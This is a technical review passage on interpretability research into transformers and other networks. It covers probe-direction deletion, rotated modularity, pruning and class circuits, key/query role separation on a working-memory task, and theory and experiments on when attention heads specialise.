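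A positive result can mislead too. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Makelov, Lange and colleagues about patching a subspace (a chosen set of directions) instead of a whole vector. This can change the output as if the intended feature had changed, even though the effect runs through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

### Modules that appear only after rotation

Measures that examine one neuron at a time can miss a module spread over many neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A is used for one job and B for another. Removing either neuron damages both jobs. But rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives one axis for A and one for B, and removing either axis damages only one job.

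Saha and colleagues tested for this in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a state at each step. The networks had 256 units and had learned several cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers searched for a set of directions for each task, removed each set in turn and measured performance on held-out trials.

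| What the search could do | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assign whole units to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate the space first | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are the functions the units apply to their inputs. The tanh networks had no modularity when measured unit by unit, but the rotation revealed a moderate double dissociation.

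The study also tested vision and language models, but by retrieval rather than ablation. In a language model, sentences with the same grammar lay close together in one subspace, and those with the same meaning lay close together in another. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model can lose one ability and keep the other.

Rotating a head's queries and keys in the same way doesn't change their dot products, or the attention weights in the plain attention formula. The individual coordinates of a key therefore have no special meaning, and a search for "the key neuron that holds the mark" depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Wang's coupling score avoids this problem because it doesn't change when the head's internal coordinates rotate.

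### Modular weights without simpler computation

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether structural modularity brings functional modularity with it. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, an image-classification transformer, by setting most of its weights to zero, then trained it further to recover accuracy. Zhang measured the modularity gap, the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. The gap was 0.27 in the original, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. It stayed at 0.27 in a control model that received the extra training without pruning.

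Part of this rise comes from where the zeros are. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the zeros in place, the gap at 70% was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

Zhang then looked for class circuits, which are small sets of nodes that reproduce the model's decision about one class, such as alligators, when every other node is set to its average value. The nodes included the query, key and value of every head. Over 100 classes, circuits contained an average of 15.0% of all nodes in the original model and 15.8% in both pruned models. Circuits for different classes did not share fewer nodes in the pruned models either. By this measure, the computation did not become more modular, even though the weights did.

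The comparison is limited because Zhang computed the modularity gap in the feed-forward parts of the model, while the circuits also ran through the attention parts. The study also covers only pruning after training, and a network trained with sparse weights from the start might be organised differently.

The circuit sizes depended on how Zhang did the ablation. Removing nodes shrinks the vectors, and a normalisation step called LayerNorm then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can make up for many missing ones. Without a limit on this amplification, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the original ones. The pruned models were also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average values, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, but the model with 70% of its weights removed kept only 50%. A larger ablation effect can therefore reflect a more fragile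 model rather than a more important part.

### Deleting one direction is not a test of necessity

A probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a quantity can be read from a network's internal vectors. Researchers often find the direction a probe relies on, delete it from the running model and check whether performance falls. Jiang shows that unchanged performance doesn't prove the model never needed the quantity, because the quantity may still be present after the deletion.

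Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as the vector (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but the network still stores y, and a new probe can read it perfectly from the second copy. Whether the model's performance falls depends on which copy the later layers use.

Jiang trained small transformers, state space models and recurrent networks on three tasks, including parity, where the network must track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After deleting one direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, and in 58 of 60 runs its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

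The stronger test deletes one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes do no better than chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. Jiang removed all these directions from the running model and compared the effect with removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity and a second task, which tracks the order of three items as they are repeatedly rearranged, deleting one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%.

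Comparing against random directions matters most when the deleted subspace is large. On the third task, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions removed 93% of its accuracy above chance, but deleting 100 random directions removed 59%. With 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%, which is much clearer evidence that the model depends on those particular directions.

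In larger pretrained models, the deletion was usually incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. On parity, the deletion still removed 71% of Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance and 89% of Mamba-130M's, with wide variation between seeds. Random deletions had only small effects on parity (2.4% and 1.3%), which rules out general damage as the explanation.

One small Mamba run did meet the conditions for a negative result. After 23 directions were deleted, a new probe for parity had an accuracy of 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, and the model still solved parity as accurately as before. The model therefore did not need a linear trace of parity at that layer, though a nonlinear one might have survived.

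## Do small transformers separate roles without being told to?

A small transformer can learn to filter with its keys and select with its queries, even when training rewards only correct answers. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, found this division in a model they trained on a working-memory test from psychology. The model had two layers with two heads each and no feed-forward layers, so it had to solve the task with attention alone.

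### Two registers to keep apart

In this test, called the reference-back task, the model keeps track of two registers that each hold one symbol. Every item consists of an instruction, a register and a symbol, and the model must answer whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. If it is "ignore", the register stays as it was. In this invented example, register 0 starts with K and register 1 with R:

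| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Right answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 0 | R | different | K | R |
| store | 1 | M | different | K | M |
| ignore | 0 | K | same | K | M |
| store | 0 | M | different | M | M |

This is a lookup with the register as the cue and the stored symbol as the answer. In the third row, the model must skip the ignored R and also the more recent M, which belongs to the other register. Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time. The best shortcut the researchers tried was right 80% of the time. It answered "same" whenever the sequence had stored that symbol in that register at any point.

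Traylor and colleagues first analysed one model that got every answer right on 1,000 new sequences. In the first layer, which performed the binding step, 85.8% of the attention stayed within the current item, and the vector at each symbol came to hold the item's instruction and register as well. In the second layer, 70.2% of the attention went to the item that had last set the register in question. Items marked "store" drew 86.8% of its attention, compared with 0.4% for items marked "ignore". Items for the matching register drew 92.5%, compared with 3.3% for items for the other register.

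These percentages show where the heads read from, but not whether the keys or the queries determine it. The researchers tested this with path patching. They changed one token in a sequence and passed the change from the first layer to the second through only the keys or only the queries.

Changing an item's "store" to "ignore" and patching only that item's keys moved attention away from the item in every case. Changing its register instead moved attention to an earlier item for the original register. The same change had no effect when made to an older item that a later one had already overwritten. Patching the query with the other register moved attention to the item last stored there, and the answer changed to match every time. Changing the current item's instruction or symbol in the query made no difference, and no change to the query drew attention to an ignored item.

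The keys therefore determined whether an item was eligible and which register it belonged to, and the query determined which register to read. This separates roles between projections, but the experiments could not show a separation between heads, because every patch went from both first-layer heads to both second-layer heads. Filtering and addressing also overlapped, since the same keys carried the instruction and the register. The patches went only into keys and queries, so they did not test whether the values held only the symbol.

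Part of the result follows from how attention works. The register to be read appears in the current item, so it can steer attention only through the query. But the model could have solved the task in other ways. Its heads could have attended to ignored items but passed on nothing from them through the values. Or, as Traylor and colleagues point out, they could have attended to every earlier copy of the current symbol.

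To see how often training produces this division, the researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five got every test answer right, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. They then measured how often a patch to the stored item's keys, or to the query, changed the answer as predicted. Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both patching tests before training was half over. Many of the imperfect models failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. Since all 20 models did much better on the task than the 80% that the shortcut achieves, a model can do the task well without passing these tests.

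Traylor and colleagues suggest that the imperfect models use some other, possibly brittle strategy. But a patch with no effect would leave the original answer in place and score close to 0%, so a score of 49% means the patch worked about half the time. These models may also keep the roles apart in places the researchers did not patch. Even the first model stored a second copy of each item's information at the position of the "same" or "different" token, though the researchers concluded that this did not affect their analysis.

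### When the training data does not reward it

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and changed the training data in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*. Their paper extends the 2024 study of the same title and repeats its figures for the first model and the 20 seeds, so it does not independently replicate those results.

In the original task, any symbol could appear with either register. In one control version, each register had its own symbols, and ignored items used these same symbols. The model still had to tell "store" from "ignore", but it could identify the register from the symbol alone. In a second control version, ignored items had their own symbols too, so the model could learn which symbols to skip.

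Models trained on the original task passed both patch tests, one for filtering through the keys and one for readout through the query. Models trained with separate symbols for the two registers passed only the filtering test. Models that also had separate symbols for ignored items failed both. The architecture was the same throughout, so it doesn't produce this division of roles by itself.

A model can fail the query test even if its keys and queries do different jobs. If a symbol reveals its register, the query can use the symbol to find the right items. Changing the register would then have no effect, although the query would still select where to read. The controls show that the training data affects which division of roles a model learns, but they don't show that the control models had no division.

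Soni and colleagues also tested whether models could handle new combinations. For some symbols, they left out the pairing with one of the two registers during training. They then tested the models on sequences that mixed familiar and new pairs. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, 5% of symbols held out | 99.8 | 99.7 |
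| Original task, 60% of symbols held out | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| Separate symbols for each register | 94.6 | 77.2 |
| Separate symbols for ignored items too | 80.8 | 88.6 |

Models trained on the original task handled new pairs almost as well as familiar ones. Role separation could explain this, because a query for register 1 works whatever symbol the register holds. But the controls don't follow the same pattern. The models in the last row had learned neither filtering nor readout, yet they did better on new pairs than the models that had learned filtering. They also did better on new pairs than on familiar ones, a result Soni and colleagues leave for future work to explain.

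The training data, rather than role separation, could also explain the difference. No symbol in the controls appears with both registers. Symbols in the original task can, so a model could learn from the data that they aren't tied to one register. Each register also had more symbols in the 5% condition (49) than in the first control (25). Soni and colleagues added the 60% condition, which left 35 symbols per register, partly for this reason. To isolate the effect of role separation, they could train several seeds on the same original task and compare how well those that pass the patch tests and those that fail them handle new pairs.

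A third register made the task harder. Models trained from scratch levelled off at 95.4%, and training them twice as long did not help. Models pretrained on the two-register task passed 95% within a few epochs and scored highest on the query test. Pretraining on the version with separate symbols helped much less. The comparison, averaged over 22 seeds per condition, suggests that a network can reuse a division it has already learned, although the two kinds of pretraining again differed in their data.

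### Two heads with opposite effects

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, studied individual attention heads on a simplified language task. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary met, John gave a book to", the next word should be Mary, the indirect object. Adhikari reduced such sentences to three names and a marker. The answer is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John", so the model has to find the name that occurs only once.

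A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly. The first head attended about equally to the first two names, and its output was closest to the sum of the right and wrong names' vectors. The second head's output was closest to the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, the two outputs cancel the wrong name:

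(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The trained heads only approximated this, since the second also contributed something along the sum.

Adhikari attributes the single head's failure to a conflict between finding the right name and copying it. A simpler explanation is that one head can't both raise and lower a name's score. Suppose a head treats all names alike and raises a name's score in proportion to the attention that name gets. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the attention weights on the three names. For "John Mary Mary", John beats Mary only if w₁ > w₂ + w₃. For "John Mary John", Mary beats John only if w₂ > w₁ + w₃. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible. A head that lowers scores in proportion to attention fails too, because names that don't occur in the sequence would then score highest. Two heads that both raise scores lead to the same contradiction.

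Under this assumption, a one-layer model needs one head that raises names and another that lowers them. Because the task requires these opposite roles, finding them is weak evidence that training tends to separate roles.

The trained heads may not treat all names alike, though. Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. In a one-layer model, the third name can't affect the ratio of the attention on the first two, so the head can't pick out the differing name within a single sequence. The pattern could still appear in an average over sequences if the head scored some names higher than others.

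When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position vectors, its accuracy was only about 70%, and the two heads had similar attention patterns. So two heads trained on this task don't always take visibly different roles.

The work can also be divided between layers. A model with two layers of one head each performed about as well as the two-head model. Adhikari tested the connection between the layers by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. In the usual induction circuit, the first layer's output mainly affects the second layer's keys. In this model, it affected both where the second head read (addressing) and what it copied (content).

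With six names, the task has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a sequence it had never seen. Adhikari doesn't report the number of random seeds, so the result shows that these divisions can arise but not how often they do.

### Elimination without lookup

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a model with six layers of six heads, far more heads than its task seems to need. The model learned to predict bijections, which are one-to-one pairings. Each sequence revealed a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and the model had to predict each output before seeing it. No input occurs twice in their task, so earlier pairs only rule out the outputs already used. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, and the ideal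 prediction gives each a probability of one third.

The model's uncertainty matched the ideal to within 0.01 bits. This required tracking which outputs had appeared, but not which input each belonged to. The task therefore tests filtering more than binding or addressing, although the paper also reports results for repeated inputs, which do require the pairing.

Agarwal and colleagues removed heads and layers in turn and averaged the results over three seeds. Removing one particular first-layer head did far more damage than removing any other head. Many heads in later layers were partly redundant. Removing any whole layer, including its feed-forward part, increased the error more than tenfold.

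These results show that the heads are not interchangeable, even though 36 heads gave the model plenty of room for a more even solution. But the removals measured only the error in the model's uncertainty, so they show how much each part matters, not whether different parts do different jobs. A layer can be indispensable because later layers depend on its output in a general way.

The researchers argue that the important first-layer head gives each token its own address, because the keys in that layer are nearly perpendicular. Over five seeds, the average absolute cosine similarity between keys was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for the researchers' random vectors. However, independent vectors with normally distributed components in 192 dimensions should average about √(2/(192π)), or 0.058, so the keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than expected by chance.

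Training gave some evidence that addressing (where the heads read from) and content (what they carry) can change separately. Between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, the attention maps hardly changed, while the heads' outputs spread out along a curve that tracked the model's uncertainty. Predictions late in the sequence improved over the same period. This evidence is only observational, because the researchers did not change the content directly and check that the addresses stayed the same.

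An informal web project, *Can a Tiny Transformer Learn to Remember?*, used a smaller version of the task with five numbers. A one-head model trained without repeated inputs learned only elimination. When an input was repeated, the model wrongly gave 99.91% of its probability to the one unused output. A two-head model, trained on data in which 30% of the sequences repeated an input, gave 99.85% to the right output.

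The project attributes elimination to one head and recall to the other. But the width, the number of heads and the training data all changed between the two models, so the second head may not explain the difference between them. The project also reports the same split across seeds without saying how many, and it infers the roles from attention maps without removing either head. In those maps, the "recall" head reads the answer just before the current input rather than the answer paired with that input. The project suggests that the feed-forward part completes the recall, but that part has fixed weights and works on one position at a time, so it can't supply a pairing that attention hasn't already brought to that position.

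### Heads that share a job

Small models most consistently divide the lookup between layers, with an earlier layer binding and a later one matching. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with two layers and one head in each. This model had to split the lookup because a small single layer can't do it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trained three models, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on the same retrieval task. In all three, the first useful head joined the two tokens of each pair, but the rest of the circuit was very different in each model. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough, and most of the remaining heads did nothing useful. The author worked out the circuits by hand from attention maps, so the number of useful heads is less certain than if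 it had been tested by ablation. Still, the differences suggest that a circuit found in one model may not describe another trained on the same task.

Several heads in one layer can also share a role. When Bietti and colleagues gave their two-layer model four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token. In the second layer, different heads shared the induction behaviour. This evidence also comes from attention maps, and the researchers note that interventions would be needed to establish which heads do what.

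*What needs to go right for an induction head?* provides such an intervention. When the second-layer heads were switched on one at a time, starting with the strongest, the loss fell with each addition. It also fell step by step when the strongest head stayed off throughout. The heads were doing the same job and their effects added up, although the model could have learned to use just one.

In the same study, networks sometimes learned a different solution when there were only two possible labels. The head that compared the cues attended to the wrong item, and the network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. A head's attention to the wrong answer is therefore not necessarily a mistake. This solution resembles the two-head solution to the indirect-object task.

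Extra heads may bring little benefit on such tasks. In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, two layers with one head each were enough for the reasoning and generalisation tasks, and adding heads made no significant difference, though it did make memorising data easier. A model with spare heads can therefore duplicate a role without losing accuracy.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, found heads with distinct roles and extensive duplication in the same model. It had an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. The prompt might contain these rules:

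A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink

The model then has to work out A S B. In the example, S gives the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

The researchers traced two paths through the model. One labels each colour with the position of its symbol in the question. Blue, for example, is labelled "third" because B is the third token in A S B. The other path computes which position the rule requires next. A decoder head compares the required position, held in its query, with each colour's position label, held in its keys, and copies the matching colour. This head therefore separates addressing from content, and different earlier heads prepare its keys and its query.

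But removing any single head from the full model did not significantly reduce its performance, because several heads could do each step. To erase the position information from the keys, the researchers removed two heads that did similar jobs. On the path to the query, removing either of two heads alone disrupted the position information, although the model stayed accurate. The heads in the published diagram have specific functions, but the diagram shows only one head per step because the researchers pruned the circuit until every remaining head had a unique role.

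This duplication also limited how far the researchers could control the answers. They swapped the positions of the two symbols at the start of the path to the keys, while keeping the query fixed. As predicted, the decoder head's attention moved from the right colour to the swapped one. The model's answers should mostly have followed if this head alone determined them, but two other decoder heads also contributed to the output, so accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the position information did not produce the same systematic shift, so the path did carry the symbols' positions, as the researchers thought.

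Tang and colleagues analysed one model in detail and found a similar circuit in a second model with more layers and fewer heads per layer. In both models, the heads had recognisable roles.

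## What decides whether heads specialise?

Many heads in Tang and colleagues' model duplicated one another. To work out when this happens and when heads take on distinct roles instead, researchers use models simple enough to solve with equations. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse one in which several heads must find the only informative token in a sequence of noise.

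### One marked token, several heads

In this single-location model, a sequence has L tokens, each a vector of D random numbers. The token at one position s, which varies between sequences, also carries a signal. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, in proportions that vary between sequences. The model must output the token at position s, and it has to learn from examples which directions identify it.

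Sagitova and colleagues call one version the flipping spike. Its signal combines two directions, u₁ and u₂. The amount of u₁ is always the same, while the amount of u₂ has a fixed size and a coin toss decides its sign.

Each head h has a single trainable vector kₕ. It scores token xₗ with the dot product kₕ · xₗ, and softmax turns the scores into weights aₕ(l). The model's estimate of the marked token is the average of what its H heads read:

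ŷ = (1/H) Σₕ Σₗ aₕ(l) xₗ

The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the marked token, divided by D and averaged over sequences:

loss = average of ‖xₛ − ŷ‖² / D

When D is large, the tokens are nearly perpendicular to one another and each has a squared length close to D. The loss for one sequence then depends only on ā(l), the weight on token l averaged over the heads:

(1 − ā(s))² + Σ ā(l)², summed over every l except s

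With five tokens and equal weights, this comes to 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8. Putting all the weight on the marked token gives 0.

The overlap between head h and direction f is the dot product m = kₕ · u_f. If a head has zero overlap with u₂, its scores don't respond to u₂. Heads have specialised when their overlaps with the signal directions differ. Two heads can have very different vectors but identical overlaps, because nearly all of the D dimensions contain only noise.

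### Together first, apart later

A head that points along u₁ favours the marked token whether the sign of u₂ is plus or minus. If the two strengths are equal, a head that points along u₁ + u₂ favours the marked token more strongly when the sign is plus, but not at all when it is minus. Two heads can therefore improve on the shared solution, where both point along u₁, if one points along u₁ + u₂ and the other along u₁ − u₂.

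Early in training, both heads move towards u₁, the average signal, because the plus and minus contributions of u₂ cancel. Later, one head turns towards u₂ and the other away from it. Sagitova and colleagues measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads started to learn u₁ at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10. Every update uses new sequences, so time also measures the amount of data used. The first phase needs slightly more than the order of D sequences, and the second slightly more than the order of D log D.

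Heads that start out identical never separate. Swapping two heads leaves the loss unchanged, so if they have the same vector, every training sequence changes both identically. Random starting weights prevent this by giving the heads slightly different overlaps with u₂. If the overlaps are equal but the vectors differ elsewhere, the randomness of the training sequences can also make the overlaps differ.

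A small difference between the heads then grows because it lowers the loss. Moving both heads towards u₂ helps on half of the sequences and hurts on the other half, whereas moving them in opposite directions gives each sign a better match from one of the heads. A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√D with u₂, so the difference has to grow about a hundredfold at D = 10,000 and about a thousandfold at D = 1,000,000. Because the growth is exponential, the time it takes increases with the logarithm of D, and the thousandfold growth takes only one and a half times as long as the hundredfold growth.

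The proof assumes that the average signal and the starting weights are small, but the simulations show the same two phases with larger values.

With more directions, the heads learn them in order, starting with the one that varies most. With three directions and eight heads, each head settled on one of the eight combinations of plus and minus, so all eight responded to all three directions. The heads have clearly specialised, but none is dedicated to a single direction such as u₁.

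Chance has a limited effect on how the heads finally divide. Sometimes too many heads start towards the same side, but some can cross over later, which makes the final split even.

### Heads that cannot switch off

Ordinary softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant to it, and the information it takes from them goes into the average.

Suppose a sequence has five tokens, one of them marked, and two heads respond to opposite signals. Head 1 scores the marked token 6, head 2 scores it −6, and both score the other four tokens 0.

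| | Weight on the marked token | Weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| Head 2 | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| Average, ordinary softmax | 0.495 | 0.126 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.981 | 0.005 |

Head 1 has nearly solved the task, but head 2 lowers the average weight on the marked token to about a half. Making head 1 sharper can't fix this. Turning head 2 down with a fixed multiplier can't either, because head 2 is the useful one when the signal flips. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax has an unavoidable error whenever opposite signals both occur with some minimum probability, even with learned multipliers.

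Their Bayes-softmax normalises all the heads together. It adds up the exponentials of every head's score for a token, then divides by the total over all heads and tokens:

weight on token l = Σₕ exp(kₕ · xₗ + bₕ) / Σⱼ Σₕ exp(kₕ · xⱼ + bₕ)

Each head h has a learned constant bₕ. In the example, where these constants are zero, head 1 contributes about 403 to the numerator for the marked token, while head 2 contributes 1 for each other token. Head 2 therefore has almost no influence on this sequence, but it regains influence when the signal flips. The name comes from Bayes' rule. If the number of possible signals is finite and each has its own head, the right vectors and constants make the formula equal to the probability that token l is the marked one, and no method can achieve a lower average loss. The heads also tend to learn single directions instead of mixtures.

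Sagitova and colleagues pruned trained models with eight heads and four signal directions, each time removing the head whose removal did the least damage. They could remove about four heads without seriously harming performance. Further pruning harmed Bayes-softmax models more than ordinary ones, as expected if each remaining head had its own role.

The contrast also appeared with handwritten digits hidden among patches of noise. Ordinary softmax heads learned vectors that blended several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned separate, recognisable digits. Surplus heads do not add noise in every model. Sagitova and colleagues point out that in another solvable model, where attention performs linear regression from examples in the context, redundant heads do no harm in the limit.

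### How much data specialisation takes

In that analysis, training longer also meant seeing more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate the two. For a fixed set of N sequences, they find the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty on large weights. They repeat this for different values of α = N/D, the ratio of the number of sequences to the token dimension.

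For the flipping spike with two heads, the solution takes one of these forms:

| Phase | Overlaps with u₁ | Overlaps with u₂ | Are the two head vectors different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equal | Both zero | No |
| Noise-fitting | Equal | Both zero | Yes |
| Specialised | Equal | Equal in size, opposite in sign | Yes |

With a strong enough penalty, the solution changes directly from symmetric to specialised at a critical value of α. Catteau and colleagues call this a phase transition because, in the limit of very large N and D, the test error has a kink at that value. The overlap with u₂ grows continuously from zero at this threshold.

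With a weak penalty, the noise-fitting phase can come in between. The heads then differ only in directions that contain no signal, because each has fitted random details of the training sequences without learning anything about u₂. This phase can also delay specialisation, so the heads need more data to find u₂.

When several directions vary independently, the heads recover them from the strongest to the weakest as the data grows. The data contains enough information to detect each direction before the heads can recover it. By the paper's formula, the best possible method detects a direction of strength ν once α exceeds 1/ν². For strengths of 5 and 4 and D = 4,000, that would be 160 and 250 sequences, and the attention model needs more in both cases. So if heads fail to specialise, that doesn't prove the data lacks the structure.

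The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and assumes a symmetry that nobody has proved for this model. Trained models matched the calculation's predictions in the cases the researchers tested, including one in the noise-fitting phase, where they trust the assumption least.

They also connect the data threshold, the critical α, to training time. When the starting weights are tiny and the penalty is strong, the critical α and the time at which the heads specialise approach the same number, once each is suitably rescaled. That number depends on how sharply the loss curves downwards where the heads have no overlap with the signal. A sudden change during training can therefore reflect how much data the model has been trained on, although other sudden changes may come from the optimisation alone.

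### Syntactic heads in BERT

Catteau and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in BERT-Small, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. It has four layers with eight heads each. They trained it from scratch on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia, with five seeds for each set size. To keep the data fixed, they hid the same words each time they reused a sequence. They evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate sequences.

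Their measure uses grammatical dependencies. In "the red car stopped", the words "the" and "red" depend on "car", and "car" depends on "stopped". For each word in 1,000 newspaper sentences, they checked whether the other word with the most attention was the one it depends on, then repeated the check with the direction of attention reversed. The score is the share of correct answers from the best head and direction.

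The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, together with abrupt changes in the loss. In runs on small datasets, the model overfitted early and the score never rose sharply. On larger datasets, the score rose abruptly during training and then levelled off, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the effect. The rise also occurred at learning rates spanning a factor of eight.

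This is good evidence that a syntactic head needs a minimum amount of data, but weaker evidence that different heads do different jobs, because the score would rise in the same way if every head learned the same pattern. The researchers also scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, using the best head for each, and all four appeared at about the same dataset size. These results therefore don't show the solvable model's strongest-to-weakest order, though the relations may be too similar in difficulty to reveal it. No experiment with BERT-Small removed the heads to see what the model lost. A regulariser that discourages syntactic attention during training would be a more direct test of whether the model needs it.

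Catteau and colleagues trained a transformer on synthetic sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. As the dataset grew, the model's predictions first matched those of a predictor that used one group, then one that used two, then one that used all three. This comparison covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show which heads used which positions.

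### Different attention without a different ability

Different attention patterns are not enough to establish useful specialisation. In the noise-fitting phase, two heads attend differently, but the model still can't use the second signal direction. In the solvable model, the overlaps with u₁ and u₂ show whether the heads have specialised usefully. Nobody knows the corresponding directions in a model trained on text, so the evidence has to come from what the heads contribute to predictions on new data.

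Heads' attention patterns can also become more distinct with little gain in performance. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) compared language models with 4 to 16 heads and a fixed total width of 512. The researchers averaged each head's attention pattern over many samples and scored how much these averages differed between heads, from 0 (similar) to 1 (nothing in common). From 4 heads to 16, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.85, while the validation loss fell only from 2.86 to 2.80. Each head also narrowed from 128 dimensions to 32, so the number of heads may not be the only cause.

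*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence from a two-layer language model without feed-forward layers. The coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains a head's weights, and it is low when many changes to those weights barely affect the loss. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Grouping the heads by the shape of their curves reproduced types that the researchers had identified separately, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. This resembles the solvable model's two phases, but the similar coefficients early on show only that the loss constrained the heads about equally, not that the heads were doing the same thing.

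Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head and looked at the predictions that suffered most. When they removed the head with the higher coefficient on code, more of these predictions involved punctuation and special characters. Both heads do the same kind of lookup, but the ablation shows that they contribute to different predictions.

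### Queries, values and depth

The single-location model omits much of what a lookup needs. In "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?", the query depends on the final letter, but in the model kₕ is the same for every sequence. The head learns what informative tokens look like in general, which is closer to filtering tokens than to looking up a particular one. Sagitova and colleagues compare it to attention with a query that doesn't depend on the input, as in some image models that find objects.

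The model also has no learned value matrix, so a head passes on whatever token it reads unchanged, and addressing and content can't become separate or interfere with each other. A value matrix might also reduce the noise from surplus heads by discarding uninformative tokens, if these occupied a different part of the vector space from informative ones. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and rule it out in their own model by spreading the noise evenly over all dimensions.

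Finally, the model has only one attention layer and no residual stream, so no head can read what another has written. The theory therefore doesn't explain when binding and matching end up in different layers. Its phases describe how heads divide several signals among themselves, and we need other models to study what happens when the query depends on the input.

### Varied data and the shortcut through position

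*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer model whose query does depend on the input. Each sequence contains ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, its answer, another ℓ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The model must then repeat the answer. Every vector already includes the identity of the previous token, so the model doesn't have to perform the binding step.

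The head can find the answer in two ways. It can match the trigger to the mark on the answer, as an induction head does. It can also use position. Both stretches of irrelevant tokens have the same length, ℓ, so when the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3, the answer is always at position ℓ + 2. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only matching still works when the two stretches differ in length.

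The choice depends on how much ℓ varies. If q(ℓ) is the probability of length ℓ, the relevant quantity is

R = largest q(ℓ)/ℓ divided by the sum of all q(ℓ)/ℓ

R is 1 when every sequence has the same length, about 0.14 when lengths are spread evenly from 10 to 19, and about 0.11 when they are spread evenly from 50 to 59. Kawata and colleagues prove that the head learns to match when R is below one threshold and relies on position when R is above another, and that both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers.

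This is because each length needs its own positional rule, while the rule "match the trigger" is the same at every length. Varying the lengths splits the training signal for position among many rules, but examples of every length strengthen matching. Adding triggers has the opposite effect, because each trigger gets a smaller share of the signal for matching. This fits the earlier result of You et al., whose Mamba models handled moved pairs more evenly after training on scattered ones.

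The proof covers one large update to the values followed by one to the combined key and query matrix. Kawata and colleagues report a similar transition in experiments with ordinary training. The result explains which kind of addressing a head learns, but not how several heads would divide the task.

More varied data can also slow learning. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small transformers to memorise 100 pairs of tokens that appeared inside ten kinds of background sequence, varying how many kinds each pair appeared in. The models often failed on unseen combinations of pair and background when each pair had appeared in very few kinds, and for some kinds no amount of extra training helped. They took longer to learn pairs that appeared in many kinds, so an intermediate number gave the best results when training was short.

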